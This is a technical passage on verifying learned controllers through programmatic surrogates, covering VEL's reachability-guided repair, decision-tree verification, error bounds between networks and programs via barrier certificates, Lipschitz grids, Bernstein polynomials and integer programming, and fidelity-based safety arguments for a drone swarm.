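The Van der Pol program reached the target in extensive simulations, but VEL could not prove that it always would. The enclosures kept growing, and the last one extended beyond the target. Wang and Zhu suggest three possible causes of such failures. The simulations may have missed a real violation, the over-approximation may have added states that the system cannot reach, or the system may break the property between control instants. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot correct the last two problems because it samples only real states, and only at the control instants.

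The oscillator program seems to have had little room for error. The published version probably contains a misprint, because its first rule would push the state away from the target. For example, at x = 0.05 and y = 0, the action is about +0.69, which drives x further to the right. If the rule begins with −6.79x instead, the state settles at x = 0.35/7.79, or about 0.045. That point is only 0.005 inside the target's edge, so a slightly oversized enclosure would not fit within the target.

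VEL responds to a failed proof by measuring how far the enclosures violate the property and adjusting the program's numbers to reduce that violation. For a requirement such as x ≤ b, the loss of a state is

max(x − b, 0),

and the loss of an enclosure is the largest loss of any state in it. If several requirements must all hold, VEL takes the largest of their losses. If it is enough for one of them to hold, it takes the smallest. The target consists of four requirements that must all hold, whereas a state avoids the obstacle if it lies beyond any one of the four sides. The loss for the whole run is

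L = max(loss of the last enclosure at the target, largest loss of any enclosure at the obstacle).

Suppose the last enclosure has x between 0.02 and 0.07 and y between −0.01 and 0.01. It extends 0.02 beyond the target, so its loss is 0.02. Suppose an earlier enclosure has x between −0.32 and −0.28 and y between 0.34 and 0.40. It would have to move up by 0.01 to clear the obstacle, so its loss is 0.01. If no other enclosure has a larger loss, L is 0.02. The proof is complete once L is zero.

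VEL computes the enclosures with Flow∗, a reachability tool that does not provide derivatives, so it uses the same kind of random search as Zhu and colleagues. In each round it averages over several random directions ωₖ and moves the program's numbers θ so as to reduce L:

θ ← θ − η × the average over k of [L(θ + νωₖ) − L(θ − νωₖ)]/ν × ωₖ,

where ν is again a small step and η is the learning rate. The main difference is that each trial is a reachability analysis of the whole starting set instead of a set of simulated runs.

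Each direction requires two such analyses, so this approach is practical only if they are fast. For a small two-layer network controlling the same oscillator, Wang and Zhu found that one analysis took more than 100 seconds with either of two leading network verifiers, so a single update with ten directions would take more than half an hour. The final check of the oscillator program, by contrast, took 1.74 seconds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) addresses this problem for neural controllers by making the reachability calculation differentiable. It alternates between bounding the network and following the plant with Taylor models, and it treats the held action as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.

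Reducing L corrects both real violations and approximation errors. For example, a program that draws neighbouring runs together more strongly may produce smaller enclosures even if the original program was already safe. However, the search may settle at a positive value of L instead of reaching zero.

VEL's loss also doesn't measure how closely the program resembles any network. Wang and Zhu train their programs directly by reinforcement learning, so the programs have no network to imitate. If the program is a surrogate, each adjustment may move it further from the network, and an engineer who wants an error bound has to compute it for the adjusted program.

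VEL adjusts only the program's numbers, while genetic programming can also change its form. It scores a population of formulas in simulation and creates new ones by combining and altering parts of the best. A reachability tool can then check the best formula and, if the check fails, supply a starting state for the next round of simulations. Simulations take little compute, so this method can try many formulas. But they do not show approximation errors, so the search may keep producing formulas that work well and still fail verification.

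### Programs compared with networks

Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 benchmarks, and it produced a verified program for each. Seven programs passed the first check. The other seven had performed well in simulation but needed adjustment before VEL could verify them. For comparison, Wang and Zhu trained neural controllers for the same tasks and ran two network verifiers, ReachNN∗ and Verisig, on them. The table shows seven of the tasks. Its last column gives the times that Sasaki and colleagues reported in 2026 for CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach on similar tasks with neural controllers.

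| Task | Final check of program | Whole VEL run | ReachNN∗ on network | Verisig on network | Direct tools on network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.56 s | 196 s | unknown | 1,512 s | 0.5–3 s |
| TORA | 3.71 s | passed first check | unknown | 83 s | 0.1–7 s |
| Unicycle | 0.75 s | 16.5 s | not applicable | unknown | 7–11 s |
| TORA, unlimited time | 0.86 s | 151 s | unknown | unknown | – |
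| Pendulum, unlimited time | 0.95 s | passed first check | 57 s | unknown | – |
| Quadrotor | 2.21 s | 16.5 s | not applicable | 697 s | – |
| Mountain car | 233 s | passed first check | not applicable | 52 s | – |

In TORA, the controller steadies a cart on a spring by turning a weighted arm. The unlimited-time version starts with all four state variables between −0.1 and 0.1. VEL proves that they stay between −1.5 and 1.5 during the run and are all back in their starting range at the end. As in toy Pong, this proves safety for unlimited time. VEL proved unlimited-time safety for three of the 14 tasks.

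Of the networks for the 14 benchmarks, ReachNN∗ verified six and Verisig eight; for four tasks, neither tool could verify the network. The final check of the program was faster than either tool's successful check of the network on every task except mountain car. Wang and Zhu attribute that exception to the task's hybrid model, for which they had not optimised VEL.

Wang and Zhu use these results to argue that verification inside the training loop is more practical for programs than for networks. The evidence supports this for the tools of 2023, especially where one check of a network took many minutes or failed. The results do not show that VEL is a better verifier, because the programs and networks are different controllers, trained separately. Wang and Zhu state that they do not intend to compare the tools' performance.

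Network verifiers have since become much faster. On TORA, Verisig needed 83 seconds in 2023, and ReachNN∗ ran for more than 13,000 seconds and produced enclosures too loose to use. In 2026, JuliaReach verified each of two TORA networks in less than 0.2 seconds, faster than VEL checked its program, and the slowest of that year's three tools took about 7 seconds. For the unicycle, the program was still faster to check than the network, but the whole VEL run took longer than directly verifying a network with 500 neurons.

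The tasks are not identical, though. The two unicycle tasks have the same starting set and target, but the TORA target published for VEL is much larger than the one in the 2026 competition, perhaps because of a missing minus sign. In cruise control, VEL's starting ranges for the two cars' speeds are a quarter as wide as the competition's. The hardware also differs, and current tools might also verify VEL's programs faster. Still, an engineer with a network of this size should no longer assume that replacing it with a program will save time. VEL's remaining advantage is that it can repair a controller that fails, whereas the direct tools only check it.

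### Decision trees in continuous time

Bastani and colleagues proved that their decision tree keeps the cart-pole safe for ten steps, but they checked safety only at the moments when the controller chooses an action. Such a check can miss violations between those moments. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that leaves its safety corridor and returns before the controller next acts.

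Schilling and colleagues' algorithm, the first to verify decision trees directly in continuous time, keeps a queue of sets of states and passes each set down the tree. At a test such as x ≤ 3, a set goes left if all its states satisfy the condition and right if none do. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the set in two. Each piece ends at a leaf with a single known action, and a Taylor model then encloses every state the plant passes through during the control period. If every remaining set lies inside sets the algorithm has already explored, the proof covers unlimited time. They used the algorithm to verify several trees that imitate neural controllers, including one for the quadrotor.

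They also prove that the general problem is undecidable over unlimited time, even if the plant's motion depends only on the action, and PSPACE-complete over a fixed time. Every known algorithm for the fixed-time problem therefore takes exponential time in the worst case.

*VESPA* returns to discrete time but follows trees for many more steps. Its results show that a proof covering a few steps may give little assurance about a longer run. The researchers selected six tree-based cart-pole controllers with nearly the highest possible reward, and all six passed a ten-step check. *VESPA* could not verify any of them for 200 steps, and it verified one for only 27. For two of the six, the researchers found runs that failed before step 200. In one case, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure.

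*VESPA* also uses failed proofs in training. For cart-pole, it traces each violating set back ten steps, to states where the controller may still be able to recover, and starts half of the new training runs there. This raised the average number of verified steps from 64 to at least 93, compared with about 85 for the same amount of training from ordinary starting states. However, the average reward fell from 496 to 423, and no tree was verified for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. Results were better for mountain car, where 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, compared with 46 for ordinary training. Earlier proofs had covered only 15–30% of the starting positions.

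Retraining can change a tree's behaviour everywhere, which is a drawback if the tree is supposed to imitate a network. The repair method of Kresse and colleagues works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each, and it changes actions only in the cells it repairs. If a set of states is about to become unsafe, the method looks for a different action with a safe continuation. Sometimes none exists, for example because a car is already going too fast to brake in time. The method then goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. If two repairs require different actions in the same cell, it has to resolve the conflict before changing the controller. The method always stops, but it may not find a repair. It repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car moving in two dimensions.

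*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a decision tree that computes exactly the same function, so a safety proof for the tree also applies to the network. The paper compares two ways of verifying the closed loop. The first encodes the whole run as a single logical formula, which can become too large to solve. The second computes a reachable set for each short stretch of the run, which is often easier but lets errors accumulate. Because the tree matches the network exactly, it may be far larger than a surrogate that only approximates the network.

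## Extending the proof to the network with an error bound

To extend a safety proof from the program to the network, write the network's action as the program's action plus an error:

π(s) = P(s) + e(s), with |e(s)| ≤ ε at every state s in the region.

A network that stays within ε of the program is safe if the program keeps the plant safe under every disturbance between −ε and ε. The proof depends on no other fact about the network, so it also covers any retrained version that stays within ε of the program.

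### The strengthened barrier condition

Two of the three conditions on a barrier certificate E concern only the starting states and the unsafe states. The controller does not appear in them, so they stay the same. The remaining condition, in continuous time, is that E must be falling wherever E = 0. An extra bit of action changes the rate at which E falls, and the size of this effect per unit of action is the *sensitivity* of E to the action. In the worst case the error pushes E upwards with its full strength ε, so the condition becomes

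rate of change of E under the program + ε × sensitivity < 0 wherever E = 0.

If there are several actions, each adds its own term. The formula is exact when the action enters the plant's equation linearly, as in the Duffing oscillator. Otherwise the solver has to treat the error as an additional variable.

At each boundary point, dividing the rate at which E falls by the sensitivity gives the largest allowable error. Over the whole boundary, ε must stay below the smallest of these values.

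The proof that the system stays in the region assumes that the error is small there. This is not circular, because the system can leave only by crossing the boundary, where the bound still holds and E is falling. The continuous-time argument uses the bound only at the boundary, so the network could differ from the program by any amount further inside.

### How much error the Duffing program tolerates

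With the first rule and an error e, the oscillator's position x changes at the rate y, and its velocity y changes at the rate −2.01y − 0.61x − x³ + e. The error affects only the velocity, so the sensitivity is the size of E₁'s slope in the y direction. The two slopes of the first certificate are

∂E₁/∂x = 83.6x³ + 8.7x²y + 2.8xy² + 0.4y³ + 88.8x² + 40.2xy + 11.3y² + 50.4x + 39.2y

∂E₁/∂y = 2.9x³ + 2.8x²y + 1.2xy² + 20.1x² + 22.6xy + 4.8y² + 39.2x + 107.4y.

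The rate of change of E₁ is the sum of each slope multiplied by its variable's rate of change. The table shows this calculation for two points almost exactly on the boundary.

| | (0, 3.39) | (−2.57, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in E₁ due to position | +943.5 | −1,911.6 |
| Change in E₁ due to velocity | −2,856.7 | +1,819.3 |
| Rate of change of E₁ | −1,913 | −92 |
| Sensitivity | 419 | 125 |
| Tolerated error | 4.6 | 0.7 |

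At (0, 3.39), friction slows the oscillator so strongly that the network could differ from the program by 4.6 without making E₁ rise. At (−2.57, 2), the spring is accelerating the oscillator back towards the centre. The change in position lowers E₁ and the growing speed raises it. These effects almost cancel, so an error of just over 0.7 in the wrong direction would make E₁ rise.

Among about two dozen points spread around the boundary, the lowest tolerance is 0.73, near (−2.58, 1.9), but a proof must also cover the points in between. Since E₁ is known, a sum-of-squares solver can search for the largest tolerated ε in a single convex problem. The rate of change depends linearly on e, so the solver only has to check the two extremes, e = ε and e = −ε.

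In the worst case, rounding in the published coefficients of E₁ could shift the rate of change at (−2.57, 2) by about 100, which is more than the margin of 92. The figure of 0.7 therefore applies to the published polynomial and may not apply to the one the solver found. Zhu and colleagues did not need this figure because they protect the network with a shield instead of an error bound.

The tolerance depends on the certificate as well as the program. The oscillator's energy, which proved the same rule safe from some starting states in the earlier example, tolerates an error of only 2.01 × |y|. That falls to zero where the boundary crosses y = 0, so the energy can't support any error bound. A small change repairs it. Let

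W = y²/2 + xy + 1.31x² + x⁴/4.

Under the first rule with error e, W changes at the rate

−1.01y² − 0.61x² − x⁴ + (x + y)e.

The set where W ≤ 8.9 contains no unsafe states, and every point on its boundary tolerates an error of 2.5. But it covers only a smaller set of starting states, such as those where x and y are both between −1.5 and 1.5. The larger invariant from E₁ covers more starting states but tolerates less error.

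### Why E has to be allowed to rise

Zhu and colleagues require that E not rise at any step, but with an error term this is impossible near the point where the oscillator comes to rest.

Suppose the network always outputs the program's action plus 0.1. The oscillator then comes to rest at x = 0.158 instead of x = 0. E₁ rises from −680 to about −679.2 as the oscillator moves there from the origin. This is harmless because the boundary is at zero, but it breaks the rule that E₁ must not rise.

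No other polynomial would do better. If E may never rise, it cannot be higher at 0.158 than at the origin. If the error then disappears, the oscillator returns to the origin, so E cannot be higher at the origin than at 0.158. E must therefore have the same value at both points. The same is true of every state that the oscillator can be pushed to by a permitted error and can return from. For any positive ε, these states fill a small region around the origin. A polynomial that is constant throughout a region is constant everywhere, so it cannot separate safe states from unsafe ones.

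A discrete-time proof needs a weaker condition: from every state with E ≤ 0, and for every error between −ε and ε, the next state must also have E ≤ 0. One way to keep the search for E convex is to fix a number λ between 0 and 1 and require

E(s′) ≤ λE(s)

for every permitted error. If E(s) is negative or zero, so is E(s′). With λ = 0.99, a step from the origin could raise E₁ from −680 to as much as −673.2, while a step from the boundary could not raise it at all. The error becomes an extra variable in the problem. For a quartic certificate of the Duffing loop, this increases the solver's matrix from 28 rows to 84.

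The tolerance from the continuous-time calculation does not carry over to the stepwise model. In one step of 0.01 seconds from (−2.568, 2), the published E₁ rises from −0.38 to −0.22 even with no error. Rounding could account for this, but the increase leaves no margin for a network that differs from the program. The stepping formula also contributes to the increase because it holds the oscillator's velocity and the spring's force fixed during the step, while both vary in the real system.

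One can avoid that formula by keeping the continuous-time equation and counting the controller's delay as part of the error. Between control instants, the network's action is up to 0.01 seconds out of date. Near (−2.57, 2), the program's action changes by about 0.2 in that time, which leaves about 0.5 of the 0.7 tolerance for the difference between the network and the program.

### Bounding the error on a grid

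The remaining task is to prove that the network's output stays within ε of the program's. Testing a million states and taking the largest difference supports at most a probabilistic bound, because the difference could be larger at untested states. The tests can support a proof if the analyst also knows a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the difference can change. The difference changes by at most L × r between two states a distance r apart.

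The analyst divides the region into cells, measures the difference at the centre of each cell, and adds L times the distance from the centre to a corner. The largest result is a proved error bound. In n dimensions, the corners of a cell with sides of length h are h√n/2 from its centre.

Suppose the region is 4 units wide in every variable, L is 10, and the analyst can add at most 0.2 for the gaps between the points. Every corner must then be within 0.02 of its centre.

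| State variables | Side of each cell | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | about 20,000 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 0.016 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 12 | 0.012 | 3 × 10³⁰ |

At a million evaluations per second, checking four variables takes 27 minutes and checking six takes about seven years. Larger cells are sufficient where the difference between the network and the surrogate is small or changes slowly, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

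The constant L is also hard to estimate well. A simple method multiplies together the largest amplification each layer can produce. The result is valid but often far too high, because the inputs one layer amplifies most are usually not the ones the next layer amplifies most.

### Bernstein polynomials

If no program exists, the analyst can build a polynomial directly from the network. A *Bernstein polynomial* of degree d in one variable is a weighted average of the network's values at d + 1 evenly spaced points, with weights that depend on the input. With more variables, the points form a grid. As their degree rises, Bernstein polynomials approach any continuous function, including a ReLU network with its sharp corners.

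Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, give a formula for the error in advance. On a region scaled to have sides of length 1, with degree d in each of n variables, the error is at most

(L/2) × √(n/d).

This guarantee is weak. For two variables, L = 10 and a target error of 0.5, it requires a polynomial of degree 200 in each variable, which has 40,401 coefficients. Halving the target error quadruples the required degree.

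*ReachNN* (2019) presents a tool that uses Bernstein polynomials but samples on a grid, which usually gives a much smaller error bound. The network only needs to have a Lipschitz constant, so the tool can handle networks that mix ReLU and tanh neurons. It verified four of six such controllers. However, the grid made it slow. On one benchmark with three state variables and a ReLU network, it took 5,487 seconds, while a competing tool designed for ReLU networks took 12.

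In another experiment, a controller for a pendulum on a cart had such a large Lipschitz constant that the error bound soon became useless. The researchers trained a new network to imitate the original while penalising a large Lipschitz constant. The new network controlled the pendulum about as well and had a much tighter error bound.

### Integer programming

That competing tool is the work of Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*. They find the largest difference by optimisation instead of sampling on a grid. For a ReLU network, this is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable b that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output y satisfies

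y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3b, y ≤ z + (1 − b).

These constraints force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. The solver searches over all on-off patterns for the state where the network and surrogate differ most, and it can rule out large groups of patterns without trying each one.

Their surrogate is a quadratic polynomial, which linear constraints cannot express, so they first replace it with linear pieces. At a chosen state they take the polynomial's tangent, then enlarge a box around that state as long as the tangent stays within a set tolerance of the polynomial. They repeat this until the boxes cover the region. The final error bound is the tolerance plus the largest difference between the linear pieces and the network. Their benchmarks needed between 4 and 156 pieces per control step.

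A linear program like the Duffing rule does not need this extra step. The difference between a ReLU network and a linear program is piecewise linear, so existing network verifiers can check directly whether it stays between −ε and ε. A program with linear rules in box-shaped regions needs one such check per region.

### Following polynomials through the layers

*POLAR* (2022) uses the network's internal structure, so it doesn't have to explore the entire state space as black-box methods do. It writes each neuron's input as a Taylor model, replaces the neuron's activation function with a Bernstein polynomial in one variable, adds an interval for the error, and passes the result to the next layer.

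For example, suppose a ReLU neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1. The Bernstein polynomial of degree two is ((z + 1)/2)², which is at most 0.25 too high. The straight line that many verifiers use, (z + 1)/2, is up to 0.5 too high. To bound the polynomial's error, the method takes the largest error at m sampled points in the interval and adds the Lipschitz constant times the interval's width divided by m. With 100 points, the bound is about 0.265.

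These grids are one-dimensional, so a network with 440 neurons would need 44,000 samples whether the plant had two state variables or 12. However, errors from early layers can grow as they pass through later ones. *POLAR* limits this growth by keeping the errors in symbolic form through the linear parts of the network. In a small example with sigmoid neurons, ordinary Taylor models produced error intervals on the order of 10²³ in the first hidden layer, while the Bernstein version gave an output error of ±0.132.

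The polynomials can also become too large to store. *BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, 2024) bounds ReLU networks from above and below with polynomials. An earlier version of the tool used memory that grew exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. The newer version stores the polynomials more compactly, and the paper reports tighter bounds than those from tools that use only straight lines.

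### One surrogate or a new one at every step

Dutta and colleagues fit a new polynomial at every control step, covering only the states the system can occupy at that moment. Such a *local* surrogate can be far more accurate than a *global* one, which has to cover the whole region. For example, the best straight line through the curve x² over an interval of width w has an error of w²/8, so narrowing the interval from 4 to 0.1 reduces the error from 2 to 0.00125.

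In their TORA example, the controller is a network with 300 neurons. For a starting set 0.1 wide in each of the four state variables, the fitted polynomial is

0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

plus squared and mixed terms with coefficients below 0.001. The surrogate is therefore almost exactly linear, and its proved error is 0.0178. Over all 20 control steps, the largest error was 0.068 and the whole analysis took 37 seconds, of which 80% went on bounding the error. When Dutta and colleagues passed only the range of the network's output to the plant, the computed sets of states became too large to use after two steps on a smaller starting set. That simpler approach failed on all ten of their main benchmarks.

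They also analysed a quadrotor model with 17 state variables, using a starting set at most 0.01 wide in each variable. Large starting sets are a problem for the method because they require either a higher degree or a larger error. Runs that spread apart before coming together again also cause trouble.

A local surrogate covers only a fixed time, and the analyst discards it after one step. It cannot serve as a shield or a readable replacement for the network, and it does not support a barrier certificate over the whole region. A global surrogate can do all three, but its ε is larger.

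A global surrogate can also support a proof over a fixed period of time. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) reverse the roles in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, using a network as the surrogate for a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every instant. They compute the states the system can reach under the network, then enlarge that set by a ball that covers the approximation error.

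The size of such a ball depends heavily on the plant. If the error changes the state at a rate of at most ε, and nearby runs separate at a rate of c, two runs from the same starting state are at most (ε/c)(e^{ct} − 1) apart after time t. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, this bound is 0.17 after one second and 14.7 after five. If nearby runs instead converge, with c = −1, the distance never exceeds 0.1.

### A lower limit for programs that jump

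A program with branches limits how small ε can be. Most neural controllers with continuous actions are continuous functions of the state, but an if-then program's action can jump at the boundary between branches. A continuous network cannot be close to the values on both sides of a jump, so ε must be at least half its size.

Any continuous network has an error of at least 0.49 at the Duffing program's jump from 0.78 to 1.76. For a decision tree that pushes with a force of either −1 or +1, ε is at least 1, so the disturbance can cancel the program's action completely. Such a tree may be a good controller, but it is a poor basis for an error bound on a continuous network. A continuous program, such as a single linear rule or a polynomial, is a better basis.

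### Searching for a certificate that tolerates the error

Several methods combine these steps for polynomial surrogates. In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations*, Sha, Chen and colleagues (2021) approximate the network by a polynomial with a bounded error and use the resulting simpler system to generate candidate barrier certificates. An SMT solver then checks which candidates are real certificates. A real certificate proves safety for unlimited time. They report that their method outperformed the leading earlier method on a set of benchmarks.

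A related method that Yang and colleagues published the same year also uses failed proofs to retrain the network. If the certificate does not cover the whole starting set, their tool finds the largest set it can cover. It then adjusts the certificate and adds a penalty to the network's reward for states near the certificate's boundary where the system is moving the wrong way. The tool repeats this until a certificate covers every starting state. The resulting proof applies only to the retrained network, and it may have been impossible to prove the same result for the original.

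In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) search for the certificate that tolerates the largest error, rather than fixing ε first. They fit a polynomial to the network by least squares, then choose the certificate and the tolerance together. This problem is not convex, so the solver may miss the best solution, but any valid solution gives a sound proof. With polynomials of degree two or three, the tolerances ranged from 0.1 to 1.8. These values are not directly comparable because each task has its own scale for the action.

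Zeng and colleagues use networks with a probability distribution over the weights instead of fixed values, so each controller is a family of networks. One certificate covers every network in the family that stays within the tolerance. To check this, they divide the state space into cells and use local Lipschitz constants, as in the grid method. On six nonlinear tasks with up to seven state variables, the weights they proved safe accounted for at least 95% of the probability. They say the main thing to improve is the amount of computation needed to divide the state space.

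Later methods change how the certificate is found and checked. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*, train a neural certificate and replace the SMT solver with three convex feasibility tests. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, enclose the network in a polynomial with an error interval and use failed certificates to guide retraining. The largest system they report has 12 state variables, the same number Yang and colleagues reported in 2021.

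### Does the error bound bring back the original difficulty?

Proving the error bound ε requires analysing the network over the whole region, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. The problem is still NP-complete for a ReLU network, and the region may be much larger than any set a reachability tool would have to consider at once.

The usual reply is that bounding ε is a static problem. It involves no plant equation and no time steps, and the verifier never feeds an enlarged set back into the network. The verifier can also split the region into pieces and check them in parallel. A failed check often returns a state where the network and the program differ too much, and the engineer can add that state to the data used to fit the program.

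*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes verifying a network on its own as difficult and verifying a closed loop as often even more difficult. But its analysis also produced questions about the network alone that challenged the leading verifiers. Removing the dynamics therefore makes the problem easier but doesn't guarantee that a verifier can solve it.

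The reply is also weaker against other static methods. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents VerSAILLE, which statically checks a network against a proved rule about which actions are safe and needs no surrogate. Li and colleagues also use a static check, inserting the network's action directly into the barrier condition.

Checking the barrier condition directly, with the network's action inserted, is also less restrictive than an error bound. A single ε has to be small enough for the point on the boundary where the least error is safe, so the Duffing network would have to stay within 0.7 of the program even at (0, 3.39), where an error of 4.6 would be safe. The network would also fail the bound if it differed from the program by 1 at (−2.57, 2), even if the difference was harmless because it slowed the oscillator. Both errors would pass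 the direct check.

An engineer can use the surrogate to find a certificate E and then test E on the network itself. The search for E is convex because the surrogate is a polynomial program, and allowing for an error during the search makes E more likely to work for the network too. A network verifier can then check whether E falls everywhere on the boundary under the network's actions. If it does, the network is safe in continuous time, and the engineer does not have to prove a value for the error bound ε. An explicit bound is still useful when the same proof has to cover many networks, such as successive retrained versions, because each new version needs only a new comparison with the program.

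## Estimating agreement between program and network from samples

If no verifier can prove an error bound for the network, an engineer can still measure how often the program and the network agree. For controllers that choose among a few actions, the usual measure is fidelity, the share of sampled states not used in fitting on which the two choose the same action. A program that returns a continuous force will almost never match the network exactly, so the engineer must count outputs that agree within some tolerance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this "empirical fidelity" with methods that force the surrogate to equal the model at every input.

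### What an average leaves out

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, report an average fidelity of 97.9% for decision trees that imitate drone controllers. Their runs last up to 200 steps. If disagreements were independent, the share of full-length runs without any would be

0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4%. An average run would contain about four disagreements per drone. A larger test set would not change this picture, because 20,000 independent states already fix the average to within about 0.2 percentage points.

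Disagreements are rarely independent, and average fidelity does not show how they cluster. A program that disagreed with the network at every step in 2.1% of runs, and never in the others, would also have a fidelity of 97.9%.

The damage from a disagreement depends on what happens after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for a bound by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε at each step and, after its first error, fails at every later step. In a run of length H, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the imitator loses the H − t + 1 steps from t onward. The expected loss is at most about εH², and never more than H. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the expected loss is about 154 of the 200 steps.

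Continuous actions can make this worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which the effect of an early error grows by a factor of at least 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling. Without the ceiling, it would grow by a factor of more than 160,000 over 200 steps.

Many errors do no harm. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) points out that the harm depends on the state in which an error occurs. High average agreement is therefore reassuring only if the disagreements fall outside the dangerous states, and they may well concentrate there. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate imitated a network that predicts house prices in California. Its fidelity score held up on ordinary test data but fell to 0.289 for the tenth of homes in the lowest-income areas, where the network was highly nonlinear.

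The surrogate that is most accurate on recorded states may not perform best when run in a loop. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) tested networks that replace part of a physics simulation. A model with a one-step error of 0.150 ran for a median of 75 steps before failing, while one with an error of 0.023 lasted 21. Like controllers, these networks run in a loop where each output affects the next input, so candidate surrogates for controllers should also be compared by running them in the loop many times.

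### Trees for a drone swarm

Farooq and Iqbal's study shows how far fidelity can support a safety argument. Drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and it can send one of 128 messages to drones within a distance of 8. The main experiments use five drones, each with its own neural controller.

A decision tree was fitted to each network using 100,000 recorded state-action pairs. Each tree is up to 15 tests deep and has about 1,800 internal nodes. Trees given the drones' raw observations reached a fidelity of 78.2%. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it to 97.9%.

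A translator then converted the trees into input for PRISM, a *probabilistic model checker*, which computes the probability that a random process satisfies a stated property. The randomness comes from the starting positions, which are uniform over the grid, and from the trees' leaves. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability measured on held-out data, 94% on average, and otherwise picks another action at random.

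A joint model of five drones would be too large, so PRISM analyses collisions one pair at a time. Adding up the results for all ten pairs gives an upper limit on the probability of any collision, if each result is correct. But a pair's behaviour depends on the drones around it, which the model describes with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

The tree model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. It failed the requirement to capture all three targets in at least half of all runs. It also scored 68.8% on how clearly the drones divide up their roles, below the required 75%. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs and reported the results for six of the 18 requirements.

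| Property | Required | Tree model, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the grid | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| Drones stay connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All three targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
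| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

On the three safety properties with simulations, the networks were slightly safer than the tree model, by at most 0.6 percentage points. These differences are probably real, since each exceeds its reported margin of error. The networks' 48.2% for capturing all targets is harder to interpret, because the paper also gives their task success rate as 73.8%, and its reward scheme defines mission success as capturing all targets.

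### What carries over to the networks

PRISM's 0.3% is a calculation about the tree model, including its estimated parts. The 0.2% is a measurement on the networks. To get from one to the other by proof, Farooq and Iqbal offer a simple bound. If a tree and a network start from the same state, their runs are identical until they first disagree, and the probability of any disagreement within H steps is at most H × ε. The network's probability of failure is therefore at most

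tree's probability + H × ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound gives no information, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous. It would guarantee a collision probability below 1% only if ε were at most 0.000035, a fidelity of 99.9965%. Counting the decisions of all five drones would raise the required fidelity further. Demonstrating even 99.9965% with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independently drawn states with no disagreements.

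Farooq and Iqbal explain the close match on safety by where the trees and networks disagree. Of all disagreements, 68% occur in crowded areas and only 7% within two cells of another drone, where a collision is close. Location is the right thing to examine, but interpreting the 7% requires knowing what share of all decisions drones make that close to each other. If that share is also 7%, the trees are no more faithful there than elsewhere. If it is only 1%, the trees disagree with the networks on about 15% of those decisions.

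The simulation, which does not depend on the trees, is the best evidence about the networks. Its collision rate of 0.2%, or about 20 collisions in 10,000 runs, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12% to 0.31%. This supports the claim that five drones starting from uniformly random positions in this grid world collide in fewer than 1% of runs. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this result does not cover drones that start in a cluster or near the edge.

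### The worst case for seven drones

With seven drones there are 21 pairs, and the pairwise probabilities add up to 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal also consider errors in the estimated behaviour of the surrounding drones. They allow up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, so the total error could reach 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. They write that this leaves the total "well below the 1% safety threshold." But

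0.41% + 1.68% = 2.09%,

which is more than twice the limit. To stay below 1%, the error could be at most about 0.028 points per pair.

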